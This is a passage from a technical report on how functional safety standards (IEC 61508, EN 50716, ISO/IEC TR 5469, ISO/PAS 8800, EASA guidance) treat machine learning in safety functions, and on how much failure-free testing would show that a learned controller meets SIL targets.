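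Usually only manufacturers deal with the row directly. Lundteigen calls IEC 61508 the manufacturer's standard and IEC 61511 the end user's standard. A refinery normally buys a safety controller that already has a certificate or a documented record of earlier use, and then configures it. If no supplier can get a learned controller certified, the refinery has none to buy.

### Does the row cover all machine learning?

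The row's title mentions both artificial intelligence and fault correction, and experts disagree about whether it covers all AI or only AI used for fault correction. Sovrano and Masetti apply it to AI in general. So does *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chipmaker Analog Devices, which lists excessive complexity among the main objections to AI.

Braband and Schäbe read the row more narrowly. They take it to cover AI that reacts to a fault in the control system, for example by changing the program while it runs. The row would then not apply to a network that decides when to close the vessel's valve, because that is the system's normal job. *AI at work* (2021) also describes the row as covering AI for error correction.

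The text supports the narrow reading. The nearby rows concern ways for software to detect and survive faults, such as error-detecting codes. Clause C.3.9 of Part 7 describes AI in terms of fault forecasting, fault correction, maintenance and supervision. It also mentions deriving rules directly from the specification and checking them against it. This description fits an expert system with written rules much better than a network trained on data.

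The purpose of the row supports the broad reading. It would be odd to discourage AI that repairs a fault in the shutdown system but not AI that decides whether to shut down, because the concerns about understandability and predictability apply at least as strongly to the second. Under either reading, an assessor would probably want written reasons for using a network at SIL 2.

Sources also disagree about whether a standard that does not mention AI allows it. Sovrano and Masetti consider ISO 26262, the safety standard for cars, the only standard they know of that allows AI, because it does not mention it. Analog Devices draws the opposite conclusion from the same omission and suggests that car makers would in theory have to fall back on IEC 61508.

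The requirements on specification, traceability and testing apply to all safety software, so a developer gains little by showing that the row does not apply. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) links the row to fault correction but still concludes that statistical machine learning cannot directly meet the functional safety standards, because developers derive its behaviour from a finite set of examples.

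### Giving the network a share of the failure budget

To get around this, Braband and Schäbe propose treating the network as statistically predictable and giving it part of the budget for random failures. The vessel's hardware uses 0.0045 of the permitted 0.005. This leaves 0.0005 for the network, so the network may wrongly keep the valve open in at most one emergency in 2,000.

They illustrate the method with a classifier that sorts objects using a single number. For the vessel, suppose the network converts its readings into a danger score and closes the valve when the score exceeds a threshold z. In real emergencies the scores follow a normal distribution, with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2. The probability of missing an emergency is then:

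Φ((z − 10) ÷ 2)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x. With a threshold of 4, the network would miss about one emergency in 740. Lowering the threshold to 3.4 would reduce this to about one in 2,000 but cause more unnecessary shutdowns.

The answer depends on the extreme tail of the distribution, where the developer has the fewest examples. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic because it assumes the true model is known. They reproduce four well-known data sets that have nearly identical summary statistics but look completely different on a graph. A model can therefore score well on average and still be wrong in a dangerous way. They want developers to disclose the model to the assessor.

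The proposal is also hard to reconcile with the standard's distinction between random and systematic failures. A frozen network that misreads a certain pattern of pressure and flow will misread it every time, so the error is systematic even though the pattern arrives at random. The figure of one in 2,000 would hold only while emergencies resemble those in the developer's sample. Braband and Schäbe accept this limit and require every copy of the system to operate in a similar environment. A supplier could not reuse the figure for a chlorine vessel if it came from a natural gas vessel.

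*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (2022) argues that the standard's tables, which link each SIL to a set of measures, hardly suit machine learning. It proposes instead a safety case that justifies the measures chosen for each system. This would suit learned controllers better but leave much more to the assessor's judgement.

### Railway rules that name machine learning

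Railway developers have less room to argue about definitions, because EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, lists "Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning" in its software architecture table. The standard makes no recommendation for or against these techniques at Basic Integrity, the grade below SIL 1, but is more restrictive for functions that need a SIL.

In April 2026 the European standards body CENELEC circulated a draft amendment, which iTeh Standards' *Railway Applications* reproduces in part. The amendment adds guidance on AI but leaves the recommendations unchanged. The committee says it cannot yet justify looser rules because there are no mature and widely accepted standards for verifying machine learning in fields such as railways. National standards bodies had until 26 June to respond, and publication is due in April 2027.

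Railway developers normally break system requirements down into software requirements, then into components and code, and check each step. With machine learning, the draft explains, they can still do this for the program that trains the network and for the software that runs it. But the network's behaviour comes from its training data, so developers cannot trace the system requirements to particular components. The data will probably also leave out some possible inputs.

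Test coverage is also less useful for neural networks. For conventional software, testers can measure how much of the program their tests have run. The vessel's written rule has two branches, and tests at 13.9 and 14.1 bar run both. A typical neural network computes every answer with the same sequence of multiplications and additions, so a single test can run every line of the program. The tester could then report 100% coverage while knowing almost nothing about how the network would respond to other readings.

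The draft lists four problems that the committee is not confident anyone can solve with existing techniques or those now in development:

- **Training data.** They must be accurate, and complete enough that the system is unlikely to meet a situation they do not represent.
- **Verification.** Testers cannot tell what their tests cover, and cannot make up for this by analysing the program's structure.
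- **Validation.** Developers use machine learning to handle cases they did not define in advance, which makes it hard to check that the network learned the right function.
- **Adversarial attacks and missing causality.** Small changes to an input can produce a wrong answer, and a network may rely on a pattern that has no causal connection to the hazard.

Ladkin (2024) likewise calls the verification and validation of machine learning in safety-critical systems an open question in *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*. But the committee's point about verification is too sweeping for small networks. Anyone with the file can read every parameter, and mathematical tools can sometimes calculate limits on what a small network will do. These tools may show that the network as a whole meets a requirement, although they do not restore the link between each parameter and a requirement.

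The amendment is less strict about AI used as a design tool. Under it, the table does not directly apply to support tools or to the production of source code. A railway developer may therefore use a language model to draft code or test cases, as long as the results pass the usual checks. If the tool's model changes over time, the developer should record which version produced the work.

EN 50716 does not bind the owner of a pressure vessel, but it belongs to the same family of standards as IEC 61508, and its committee considered machine learning well after the 2010 edition of IEC 61508 was published. An assessor who is unsure what to ask about the vessel's network could reasonably start with the four problems in the draft.

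### What the third edition changes

IEC has nearly finished a third edition of IEC 61508. It registered the final draft of the software part for approval on 1 June 2026, according to *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a listing from the Albanian standards body DPS. Voting closed on 13 November, according to Genorma's *IEC 61508-3 ED3*, a catalogue entry that still shows the edition as in development. The 61508 Association expects publication in early 2027, according to its *Standards Development*.

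The new edition contains little guidance on how to develop learned software. The February 2025 draft of the software part covers AI only by referring to outside guidance. Genorma's list of significant changes to the final version covers traceability, regression testing and software tools, but includes nothing on AI or the "not recommended" row. A company planning a learned safety function should therefore check the published table before assuming that the row has gone.

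Part 1, which contains the general requirements, is clearer about whether the standard applies. Its 2025 draft sorts AI into technology classes taken from newer documents, mainly ISO/IEC TR 5469. The draft covers class I, the technology that existing safety standards can handle, and covers class II only in combination with a further specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It excludes class III, although a company may still assign a SIL to the hardware that runs it.

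The two drafts do not quite match, because the scope of the software part lists all three classes without conditions. This may be an editing slip, but if it remains in the published version, a supplier could cite the software part to argue that even a class III network is within the standard. An assessor should be sceptical of that argument, since developers must use the software part together with Part 1.

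The third edition also has separate guidance on data-driven systems, in which engineers configure general-purpose software with data for each site. A neural network's parameters should not count as this kind of data, though a developer might argue that they do. The data for a railway junction specify, for example, which signal protects which track, so an engineer can check each entry. A single network parameter has no such meaning for an engineer to check.

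### Who may assess the shutdown function

A functional safety assessment is an independent judgement of whether a safety function has met the standard. For the design and software phases, the 2010 edition sets the assessor's minimum independence according to the SIL:

| | Familiar design | New or complex design |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Independent person | Independent person |
| SIL 2 | Independent person | Independent department |
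| SIL 3 | Independent department | Independent organisation |
| SIL 4 | Independent organisation | Independent organisation |

An independent person may be a close colleague, but must not have been directly responsible for the work. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work. An independent organisation has separate management and resources, so another part of a large company can sometimes qualify. For the hazard analysis and operation, the required level of independence depends on how many people an accident could kill or injure, not on the SIL.

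A neural network in a shutdown function would be complex and new, and few companies have experience with anything similar. The vessel's SIL 2 function would therefore need approval from at least an independent department, and a SIL 3 version would need approval from an independent organisation. At SIL 1, one colleague could approve a learned safety function, and the AI row would not require special justification.

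The third edition adds separate minimum levels of independence for verification and validation. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3*, it also has more detailed requirements for people's competence. Competence may be harder to arrange than independence, because an expert on shutdown valves may never have examined training data, and a machine-learning specialist may not know how a vessel fails. The assessment would probably need both kinds of expertise.

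IEC does not certify products. Lundteigen explains that manufacturers usually hire an outside company, such as exida or one of the TÜV companies, to issue a certificate. Schäbe works for TÜV Rheinland, so at least one expert at a certifier supports the narrow reading of the AI row, although an article does not commit the company to that reading.

A certificate for the controller would not complete the vessel's assessment, because the SIL applies to the whole function, from sensor to valve. The plant's owner would still need to show that the network's training covered this vessel, its gas and its sensors. The owner should involve the assessor during safety planning, before anyone trains the network, because the two must agree at that stage on the reasons for using AI.

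## What do the newer standards for AI in safety functions require?

The newer standards call for evidence about data and training as well as code, and they are mostly written for models that stay frozen in service. The most general is ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), which supplies the technology classes used in the draft third edition of IEC 61508. As a technical report, it gives advice but sets no requirements. Its successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, will set requirements but was still in draft in mid-2026. Car makers have a separate specification, ISO/PAS 8800, and aviation bodies are preparing their own.

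IEC documents that give advice but contain no requirements can still matter in a lawsuit. Ladkin points out that courts use them as a guide to how the profession thinks work should be done.

### Six levels of use

TR 5469 covers AI inside a safety function, AI that controls equipment while a non-AI function keeps it safe, and AI that engineers use only to develop a safety function. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), which reproduces the report unchanged, divides these uses into six levels. For the pressure vessel in the earlier example, they might look like this:

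| Level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, and able to make its decisions automatically | A network closes the shutdown valve |
| A2 | In the safety system, but unable to make its decisions | A network checks whether the pressure sensor is drifting |
| B1 | Used only to develop a function that decides automatically | A language model writes the shutdown rule |
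| B2 | Used only to develop a function that cannot decide automatically | A language model drafts an alarm display |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A learned pressure controller changes how often the shutdown function must act |
| D | Outside the safety function, and separated so that it cannot affect it | A network forecasts energy use on an isolated computer |

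The levels describe the AI's position, not how dangerous the equipment is. A network that closes a valve is at level A1 whether the function needs SIL 1 or SIL 3, so a developer has to work out the SIL separately.

### Three classes of technology

The report also sorts AI by how well engineers can show that it has the properties a safety function needs:

- **Class I:** existing safety standards are enough to develop and review it.
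- **Class II:** existing standards cover only part of it, but developers can identify extra requirements and methods for the rest.
- **Class III:** existing standards are not enough, and nobody knows of extra methods that would fill the gap.

At levels A1 to C, developers can apply the existing standards to Class I technology, but Class II technology needs additional requirements suited to its use. The report describes no acceptable way to use Class III technology at these levels, because no adequate methods were known when it was published. At level D, developers can apply the existing standards to all three classes, since the AI cannot affect the safety function.

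One product can contain components from several classes. The code libraries that run a neural network are ordinary software, which engineers can review under IEC 61508, so they belong in Class I. The deep-learning model itself is more likely to be in Class II or III.

For Class II, TR 5469 suggests looking separately at how developers acquire the data, how they train the model, and how the finished model produces its outputs. At each stage, developers choose the properties they need, find methods to achieve them, and set criteria for accepting the results. They then have to make an overall argument connecting these criteria to a general test of acceptable risk, such as whether the risk is as low as reasonably practicable.

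For the factory safety camera, the developer might require pictures of crouching people in glare at the data stage. At the training stage, the developer could limit the share of people the network misses in pictures not used for training, and at the output stage, the delay before the robot stops. The report does not give values for these limits. It also presents its classification as an example, so a developer and an assessor could reasonably put the same network in different classes.

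### Placing three learned systems

Suppose the vessel's shutdown network is frozen, with three inputs and 20 neurons, and its developer has proved that it always closes the valve above 14 bar. The network is at level A1. The report allows developers to treat a learned model as Class I when they can analyse and verify its parameters and apply validated engineering knowledge to it. The proof supports treating the network as Class I for the 14-bar limit.

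But the company wanted a network to close the valve before the pressure reached 14 bar if temperature and flow suggested a runaway reaction. No rule defines the right answer in those cases, so the proof does not cover them. Class II is therefore the better choice, with extra evidence that the training data include enough kinds of runaway. If the proof covered everything the network had to do, Class I would be easier to defend.

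The safety camera, which uses a large vision model, is also at level A1 because it stops the robot by itself. To put the model in Class II, the company would need a credible method for addressing each known weakness. The report gives several examples of these weaknesses. A replacement sensor or different lighting can make new images unlike the training images, and researchers have made image models fail by putting stickers on objects. If the company cannot convincingly show that the camera detects people in unfamiliar poses, the model is in Class III and should not be part of the safety function.

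Giving the camera a supporting role might not help. If a conventional light curtain stops the robot and the camera only slows it down earlier, the camera would be at level C, where the report still has no route for Class III technology. This seems too strict for a device that only adds protection. To move the camera to level D, the company would have to show that the camera could not interfere with the light curtain in any way.

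Suppose a network takes over the vessel's ordinary pressure control and adjusts its own parameters every night. The report's classification table allows learning in service only at level D. But its example of level C is AI that changes how often a safety system has to act, which almost any process controller can do, so this network may belong at level C, where it could not keep learning.

The earlier calculation assumed that ordinary control would fail once every five years, which led to one burst in 100,000 years. If the learning controller let the pressure climb once a year instead, the rate would rise fivefold to one burst in 20,000 years, even with the relief valve and shutdown function working as designed. To reach level D, the company would have to limit how often it could cause an emergency, however the controller changed.

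A later clause in the report is less strict. It recommends considering learning systems "very carefully" before using them at levels A to C, which implies that such use may be possible. A developer could cite that clause, but the table's restriction is easier to justify because, as the report's introduction explains, the behaviour of a model that keeps learning gradually moves away from what engineers tested.

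### What TS 22440 will make mandatory

The successor to TR 5469 grew out of BSI's proposal *PNW TS 65A-1100 ED1*, which argued that industries found it hard to adopt AI because general safety standards did not cover it comprehensively. On 6 May 2024, ISO/IEC deleted the original single-document project and registered the first part of a new series. Part 1 will contain requirements, Part 2 guidance and Part 3 examples. According to BSI, the working group combines experts from the international committees on AI and functional safety.

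ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* series makes nothing mandatory yet because it is still in draft. The comment period on a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026, according to the ISO/IEC listing, and the series was still a draft in June, according to the slides in *AI-based Tooling* (2026) from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety systems.

Part 1 will set requirements for the properties, processes, methods and architectures of AI in safety-related functions. It will also cover conventional functions that protect AI-controlled equipment, and AI used in development. The German standards body DIN, which plans to adopt Part 1, describes it as a document for use with the applicable safety standards, so a developer would still need to meet IEC 61508.

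A company that wants to claim that the vessel's network conforms to the third edition of IEC 61508 may also have to follow TS 22440, because the 2025 draft of the edition's general requirements covers Class II technology only in combination with that specification. The third edition is expected in early 2027 and could come out before TS 22440. If it does, the company and its assessor will have to agree on temporary requirements for Class II.

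Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, described the direction of the work before a meeting of the group in October 2025. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (2025), he criticised people who put data into a system and cheer if it behaves nicely. He wanted them to manage their requirements, control versions and provide solid proof that the concept is valid, even where the required risk reduction is below SIL 1.

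For the vessel's network, managing requirements would mean writing down, before anyone starts training it, when the valve must close. Proving the concept would mean showing that temperature and flow give early warning of a runaway reaction. Version control would have to cover more than the training data. In *ISO/IEC DTR 5469 out for review* (2022), Ladkin cites research showing that the same data in a different order can produce a network that behaves differently, so the company should also record the order of the data and the training settings.

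Kindermann thinks an engineer who used AI in a safety function today would have to explain why they took the risk. Like the ACEC Research Institute, however, Kindermann expects that engineers may one day have to explain why they did not use AI.

### Road vehicles

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, works with two older car standards. ISO 26262 covers faults such as broken hardware and design errors. ISO 21448 covers equipment that works as built but is not good enough for the conditions, such as a camera that cannot see a pedestrian against a low sun. A learned model's wrong answers fit the second category well. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 and ISO 26262 together to a learned model that estimates a car battery's remaining charge.

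Under ISO/PAS 8800, developers begin with an argument for why the system will be safe and a set of safety requirements for the AI, then go on to data management and model development. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) lists what the requirements should draw on:

- what the AI has to do
- the safety requirements that the rest of the car places on it
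- the range of inputs it may receive
- the safety properties it needs
- analyses of how it could fail
- weaknesses found during operation

The last item makes experience after release part of the evidence. If drivers report that the battery estimate is too high in severe cold, the manufacturer should write a new requirement that addresses this, add cold-weather data and test the revised model. The AI developers may also have to go back to the car's designers. For example, if no available model can meet its accuracy requirement, the designers could keep a larger reserve in the battery.

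ISO/PAS 8800 gives less guidance on how accurate a model must be. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that the specification shifts the focus from the program to the data and tools, but criticises it for assuming that somebody has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole car into an error rate for the AI. According to the paper, nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves in some conditions and hand control back to a driver when necessary.

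A project led jointly by Chinese and American experts is meant to provide such numbers. In *China bringt ersten internationalen Standard für KI-Sicherheit im Automobilbereich auf den Weg* (王, 2026), Li Bo of China's automotive standards research institute said that automated driving may fail at most once in 10,000 operating hours. The standard would divide this allowance among the AI subsystems and driving situations. If five subsystems had equal shares, and a failure of any one counted as a failure of the car, each could fail at most once in 50,000 hours.

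A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving itself for an hour a day, could then have ten failures a day. The limit is ten times looser than the weakest limit for SIL 1. The two limits may not cover the same events, though, since Li did not say that every failure would be dangerous. The road-vehicle AI group at ISO has also begun a technical report on how to measure AI safety, according to DIN's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. As a technical report, it would not set binding limits.

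### Aviation

The standards bodies SAE in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic systems, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. In 2021, their working group published a statement of concerns about AI. According to ELISA, the group planned to publish the standard at the end of 2026.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft, has published guidance as a concept paper. The second issue came out in 2024, and a third was open for comment in 2026. The paper describes the evidence the agency expects to ask companies for, but it is not law.

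EASA calls its approach learning assurance. The applicant first defines the conditions in which the model will operate, such as the range of altitudes, weather and runway types for a system that recognises runways. The applicant must then show that the data are complete and representative for those conditions, and keep the test data separate from the training data. It must also show that the trained model works on data not used in training, that small changes in the input do not cause large errors, and that the model behaves the same way once installed on the aircraft's computer.

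The second issue covers only models frozen when the agency approves them. Companies also have to plan which data to record in service so they can keep checking the model's safety. An airline's recordings could therefore help train the next version, but the aircraft could not update its own model between flights.

| | Data | Training | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| TR 5469 | Look for ways in which operating conditions could differ from the training data | Train before release if the AI could affect a safety function | Watch for changing conditions, and check when an update is safe |
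| ISO/PAS 8800 | Define the inputs and manage the data as part of the safety work | Develop the model to meet requirements based on safety analyses | Turn weaknesses found in use into new requirements |
| EASA concept paper, second issue | Show that the data represent the defined operating conditions | Show that the model works on unseen data and is stable | Keep the approved model frozen and monitor its safety |

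EASA's guidance is the most useful of the three for an engineer who has to defend a model, because it connects the evidence to defined operating conditions. Joyce, Ghahremani and colleagues (2025), in *Why ISO/PAS 8800 is pivotal across all technology sectors including aerospace*, argue that most of the car specification would work in other industries. A process plant could borrow from both documents, but its assessor would still need to accept them, since neither was written for process plants.

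### Ladkin's objection about feedback

Ladkin argues that TR 5469 misdescribes how some AI systems work. He says the report treats AI as a store of knowledge that a conventional program consults for predictions, much as a doctor might ask an image model whether a scan looks normal.

A learned controller works differently. Ladkin's main example is a modified F-15 fighter that NASA flew in the early 2000s. Its neural network adjusted the controls so that the pilot could still fly normally after the aircraft lost some of its control surfaces. The network output commands that changed the aircraft's motion and therefore the network's next inputs. No conventional program stood between a question and an answer, and a wrong command could cause harm directly.

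This difference affects what counts as evidence. Suppose a reactor's temperature drifts from its target, and the drift grows by 20% a minute if uncorrected. A good controller removes 25% of the current drift each minute, so the drift shrinks by 5% a minute. A learned controller that removes only 19% lets it grow by 1% a minute. On recorded data, the two controllers' corrections would look similar, differing by only 0.3°C when the drift is 5°C. But after 100 minutes of operation, the good controller would reduce a 5°C drift to 0.03°C, while the learned one would let it grow to 13.5°C.

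Ladkin concludes that a controller has to be accurate for every input in its operating range. A model that a program calls needs to be accurate only on the queries the program sends. An engineer can list those queries more easily than all the states a reactor might reach, particularly when the controller's errors can create new states.

The published report addresses part of Ladkin's objection, which he first made in April 2021 about an early draft. The text he quotes in 2024 describes an algorithm that takes information from a model. The published report describes a model that calculates outputs from its parameters and inputs, with safety depending on both the model and the parameters. This fits a neural controller better, because the parameters contain what it learned and the surrounding code only does the arithmetic. The report also defines "AI model", a term Ladkin had complained was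 undefined.

The report still gives a prediction as its example of an output. A note to its three-stage diagram states that the diagram omits feedback loops for AI systems that are tightly bound into decisions or that change the real world. The report also warns that a learning system could try random actions on a dangerous process while it explores. It therefore raises the problem but does not explain how to develop or test a controller in a feedback loop.

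TS 22440 could fill this gap, since it covers system architectures, but its published scopes do not mention feedback control. Until the gap is filled, an assessor should not accept accuracy on recorded data as enough evidence for a learned controller. The developer should also test the controller while it operates a simulated or real plant, so that its mistakes affect the inputs it receives next.

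## How much testing would show that a learned controller is safe enough?

Testing alone can show that a learned controller meets the looser safety targets, if the controller does not change and the test conditions resemble those in service. Testing a fleet of 1,000 units could show within about four months that a controller fails dangerously less than once in a million hours. For the strictest targets, the same fleet would need decades or centuries. Retraining the controller weakens the evidence already collected.

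### Hours without a failure

Suppose a controller fails dangerously at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). If a tester sees no failure in T hours, the true rate is unlikely to be so high that the test would almost certainly have exposed it. For a confidence level C, the tester finds the rate at which the chance of a failure-free test falls to 1 − C:

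e^(−λT) = 1 − C, so λ = −ln(1 − C) ÷ T

After testing with no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about three divided by the number of test hours, because −ln(0.05) is 2.996. SIL 2 allows at most one failure per million hours for a function in continuous use. Showing that a controller meets that rate takes about 3 million failure-free hours, which is 342 years for one unit or 125 days for 1,000 units running at once.

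The 95% confidence level means that a controller that fails once in a million hours on average would have had only a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that the controller is safe. At 99% confidence, the test takes 4.6 million hours.

| | Loosest permitted rate per hour | Failure-free hours at 95% | One unit | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
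| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 years | 4 months |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 years | 3.4 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 34,200 years | 34 years |

IEC 61508 has its own table of test hours, in an annex that gives guidance rather than requirements. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces the table. The annex uses the strictest failure rate in each band, so its figure for SIL 2 is 30 million hours.

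If a controller fails once during a test of fixed length and nobody changes it, it can still meet the target, but the test has to last 4.7 million hours instead of 3 million.

### Functions that act only on demand

The pressure vessel's shutdown network has to act only in an emergency. If it fails with probability p each time, the chance that it handles n emergencies in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To show at 95% confidence that p is below 1%, the tester needs:

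0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) ÷ ln(0.99) = 298.07

That means 299 emergencies without a failure. The vessel has a real emergency about once every five years, so waiting for that many would take almost 1,500 years. But a test bench can feed the network readings from 299 emergencies in a row, which takes about 50 hours at ten minutes each.

The vessel's network has a stricter target of at most one missed emergency in 2,000. Showing that it meets this target takes 5,990 emergencies, or 42 days of bench testing. Engineers can test it this quickly because they can skip the years in which the shutdown function has nothing to do, which isn't possible for a controller that acts every second.

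In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper, Butler and Finelli calculated how test time depends on how often a system receives input. They assumed that the system's allowed probability of failure was one in a billion during a ten-hour mission, and that each test takes a tenth of a second. The expected test time is 1.14 million years if the system receives ten inputs a second, and 1.32 years if it receives one a day. They considered the second figure optimistic, since slower systems usually take longer to process each input and testers also have to work out whether each answer is right.

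The tests must also include different kinds of emergencies in realistic proportions. A developer with 60 recordings of runaway reactions could make 100 slightly altered copies of each, but the resulting 6,000 tests would provide far less evidence than 6,000 separate emergencies.

### Why testing cannot reach the strictest targets

Aircraft makers often work to a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli used a similarly strict target and found that even testing 10,000 copies at once would take about 114 years to produce one expected failure.

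Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion with a different argument. If an engineer knows nothing about a program except that it has run for t hours without failing, there is a 50:50 chance that it will run for another t hours without failing. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, the engineer must therefore first observe the program running for a billion hours without failure.

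Finding and fixing faults does not solve this problem, because each further gain in reliability takes more testing. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, testing time rose almost twelvefold while the average time between failures rose less than fourfold. Testers first find the faults that cause failures most often. The remaining faults take longer to appear, and fixing them improves reliability less.

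Neither paper rules out testing for more modest reliability targets. Butler and Finelli class one failure in a million hours as "moderate" reliability. Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing plants so that they don't rely on near-perfect software, and note that British nuclear guidelines don't allow anyone to claim that software will fail less than once in 10,000 demands.

### Do the tests match service?

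The formulas hold only if the controller encounters the same mix of conditions in service as in the test. Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, insist that the mix must be identical, not just similar, because one new input can cause failures. They describe software whose developer was sure it did not depend on GPS signals. When assessors switched on a GPS jammer, the software soon stopped working properly.

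Learned controllers are especially sensitive to such changes, which machine-learning engineers call distribution shift. Suppose the factory safety camera from the earlier example detects a person in 10,000 tests in a row, 9,900 in good light and 100 in glare. From the combined results, an engineer would estimate that it misses at most 0.03% of people. But a camera that missed 3% of people in glare and nobody in good light would have about a one-in-20 chance of passing every test. In a factory where half the encounters happen in glare, that camera would miss 1.5% of people, 50 times the estimated limit.

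In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) propose counting evidence separately for each situation, such as rain at night, then weighting the results by how often each situation occurs. They tried this on a network that detects people and vehicles in road images and found weak spots and gaps in the data that a single overall failure rate hid. A supplier could recalculate the camera's failure rate for a new factory by changing the weights.

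The drawback is that the method requires so many tests. Ten conditions, each with two possible values, produce 1,024 situations. Showing a failure probability below 1% in every situation would take more than 306,000 successful tests. The method also covers only conditions that somebody thought to list, so it would not have found the GPS problem.

Herd and colleagues want to collect much of the evidence in shadow mode, in which a network receives live readings but its outputs have no effect on safety. This suits the vessel's shutdown network, because its readings before an emergency are the same whether or not it is connected to the valve. It suits the pumping station's network less well, because another controller sets the pump speeds, so the network is never tested on the tank levels its own commands would have caused.

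Someone must also notice every failure. If the network overlooks a runaway reaction, the rising pressure will reveal it, but if the safety camera overlooks a person in shadow mode, the miss goes unnoticed unless another sensor or a reviewer spots it. When reviewers catch only half the misses, the test has to be twice as long.

### Can a fleet share its test hours?

The four-month figure for 1,000 units assumes that an hour on one unit is worth as much as an hour on any other. Daniels and Tudor object that running a million copies for an hour each is little evidence that one copy will run for a day. A program that mishandles 29 February could start on 1 March 2016, run for 35,040 hours without failing, and then fail on 29 February 2020. Adding more copies would not have revealed the fault any sooner.

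A plant's operating conditions change with the seasons, even if the parameters of the network controlling it are fixed. A fleet in one country could collect 3 million hours between May and August without a single frost. Because every unit has the same parameters, hundreds of them could then fail together on the first cold night. A better test would spread the units across different climates and last at least a year, even if a shorter one could collect the required number of hours.

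Successive commands from one unit are not independent either. The pump network issues a command every minute, and the tank at 3:01 is in almost the same state as at 3:00. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, cite earlier work showing that even slight dependence between outcomes can significantly change a reliability estimate.

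### What simulation can add

Ten computers that each simulate a plant at 1,000 times real speed could produce 3 million hours of operation in under two weeks. That would be enough hours, but the resulting upper limit on the controller's failure rate would apply only to the simulator.

The real failure rate also includes failures in conditions the simulator leaves out. Suppose it omits conditions that occur 0.1% of the time, such as a half-blocked sensor pipe, and the controller fails once in every 100 hours of them. Those conditions alone would cause one failure per 100,000 hours, ten times the SIL 2 limit, and no number of simulated hours would reveal this.

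Simulation is more useful for finding faults than for proving that none remain. It can create thousands of rare emergencies that would be too dangerous to stage, and it lets a closed-loop controller respond to the effects of its own commands. A long simulation without failures can also justify some confidence in a controller before it enters service, and that confidence can shorten the real test.

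### Using evidence from before the test

A Bayesian calculation combines test results with a prior, the engineer's belief about the failure rate before testing. Few engineers could justify a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible failure rate. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) therefore starts from a simpler case, in which an expert makes a claim but is not certain of it.

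Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, developed this approach for driverless cars. The engineer states only the probability θ that the failure rate is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. The method then considers every prior that fits this belief and uses the most pessimistic one. After n failure-free hours, the confidence that the rate is below a required limit p is at least:

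θ(1 − ε)ⁿ ÷ [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

Suppose the limit is one failure in a million hours and the goal is one in 100 million. The hours needed for 95% confidence then depend heavily on the engineer's starting belief:

| Prior confidence that the controller meets the goal | Failure-free hours needed | 1,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 755,000 | 1 month |
| 50% | 2.97 million | 4 months |
| 10% | 5.2 million | 7 months |

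With 90% prior confidence, the test is a quarter as long as it would be without a prior. But the engineer needs good reasons to be 90% sure that the controller is 100 times better than required. In the example from Zhao and colleagues, those reasons include the fact that the learned system is backed up by simple, conventional safety equipment, which engineers can verify in the usual way. Such confidence in a neural network on its own would be much harder to justify. Failure-free testing also cannot support any claim stricter than the goal, because the engineer has expressed no belief about lower failure rates.

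*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly concludes that high prior confidence could make road testing feasible. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that an engineer can conclude from only 1,000 hours of testing that a system has even odds of running for a million hours without failure only if they believed the odds were nearly even before testing began.

Assuming less about a program's failure probability before testing can greatly increase the number of tests needed. Salako and Muhammad calculated how many demands a program must handle to give 99% confidence that it will also handle the next 46. If the engineer treats every failure probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, 4,602 successes are enough. If the engineer commits to only part of that belief and assumes the worst about the rest, the program needs 46,861. With some vaguer beliefs, no number of successes after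 a single failure would be enough.

### What retraining does to the count

Daniels and Tudor say that any change to software restarts the test, unless the developer can justify keeping the earlier results. That is hard for a retrained network because retraining can alter every response.

Zhao and colleagues offer a way to keep part of the credit. The engineer states how likely it is that the new version is no worse than the old one. Suppose the old network has completed the 755,000 hours in the first row of the table:

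- If the engineer is certain that the new network is no worse, it needs no further hours.
- If the engineer is 99% sure, it needs about 206,000 more.
- If the engineer is 80% sure, it needs about 1.9 million more, which is over twice as many as the old network needed.

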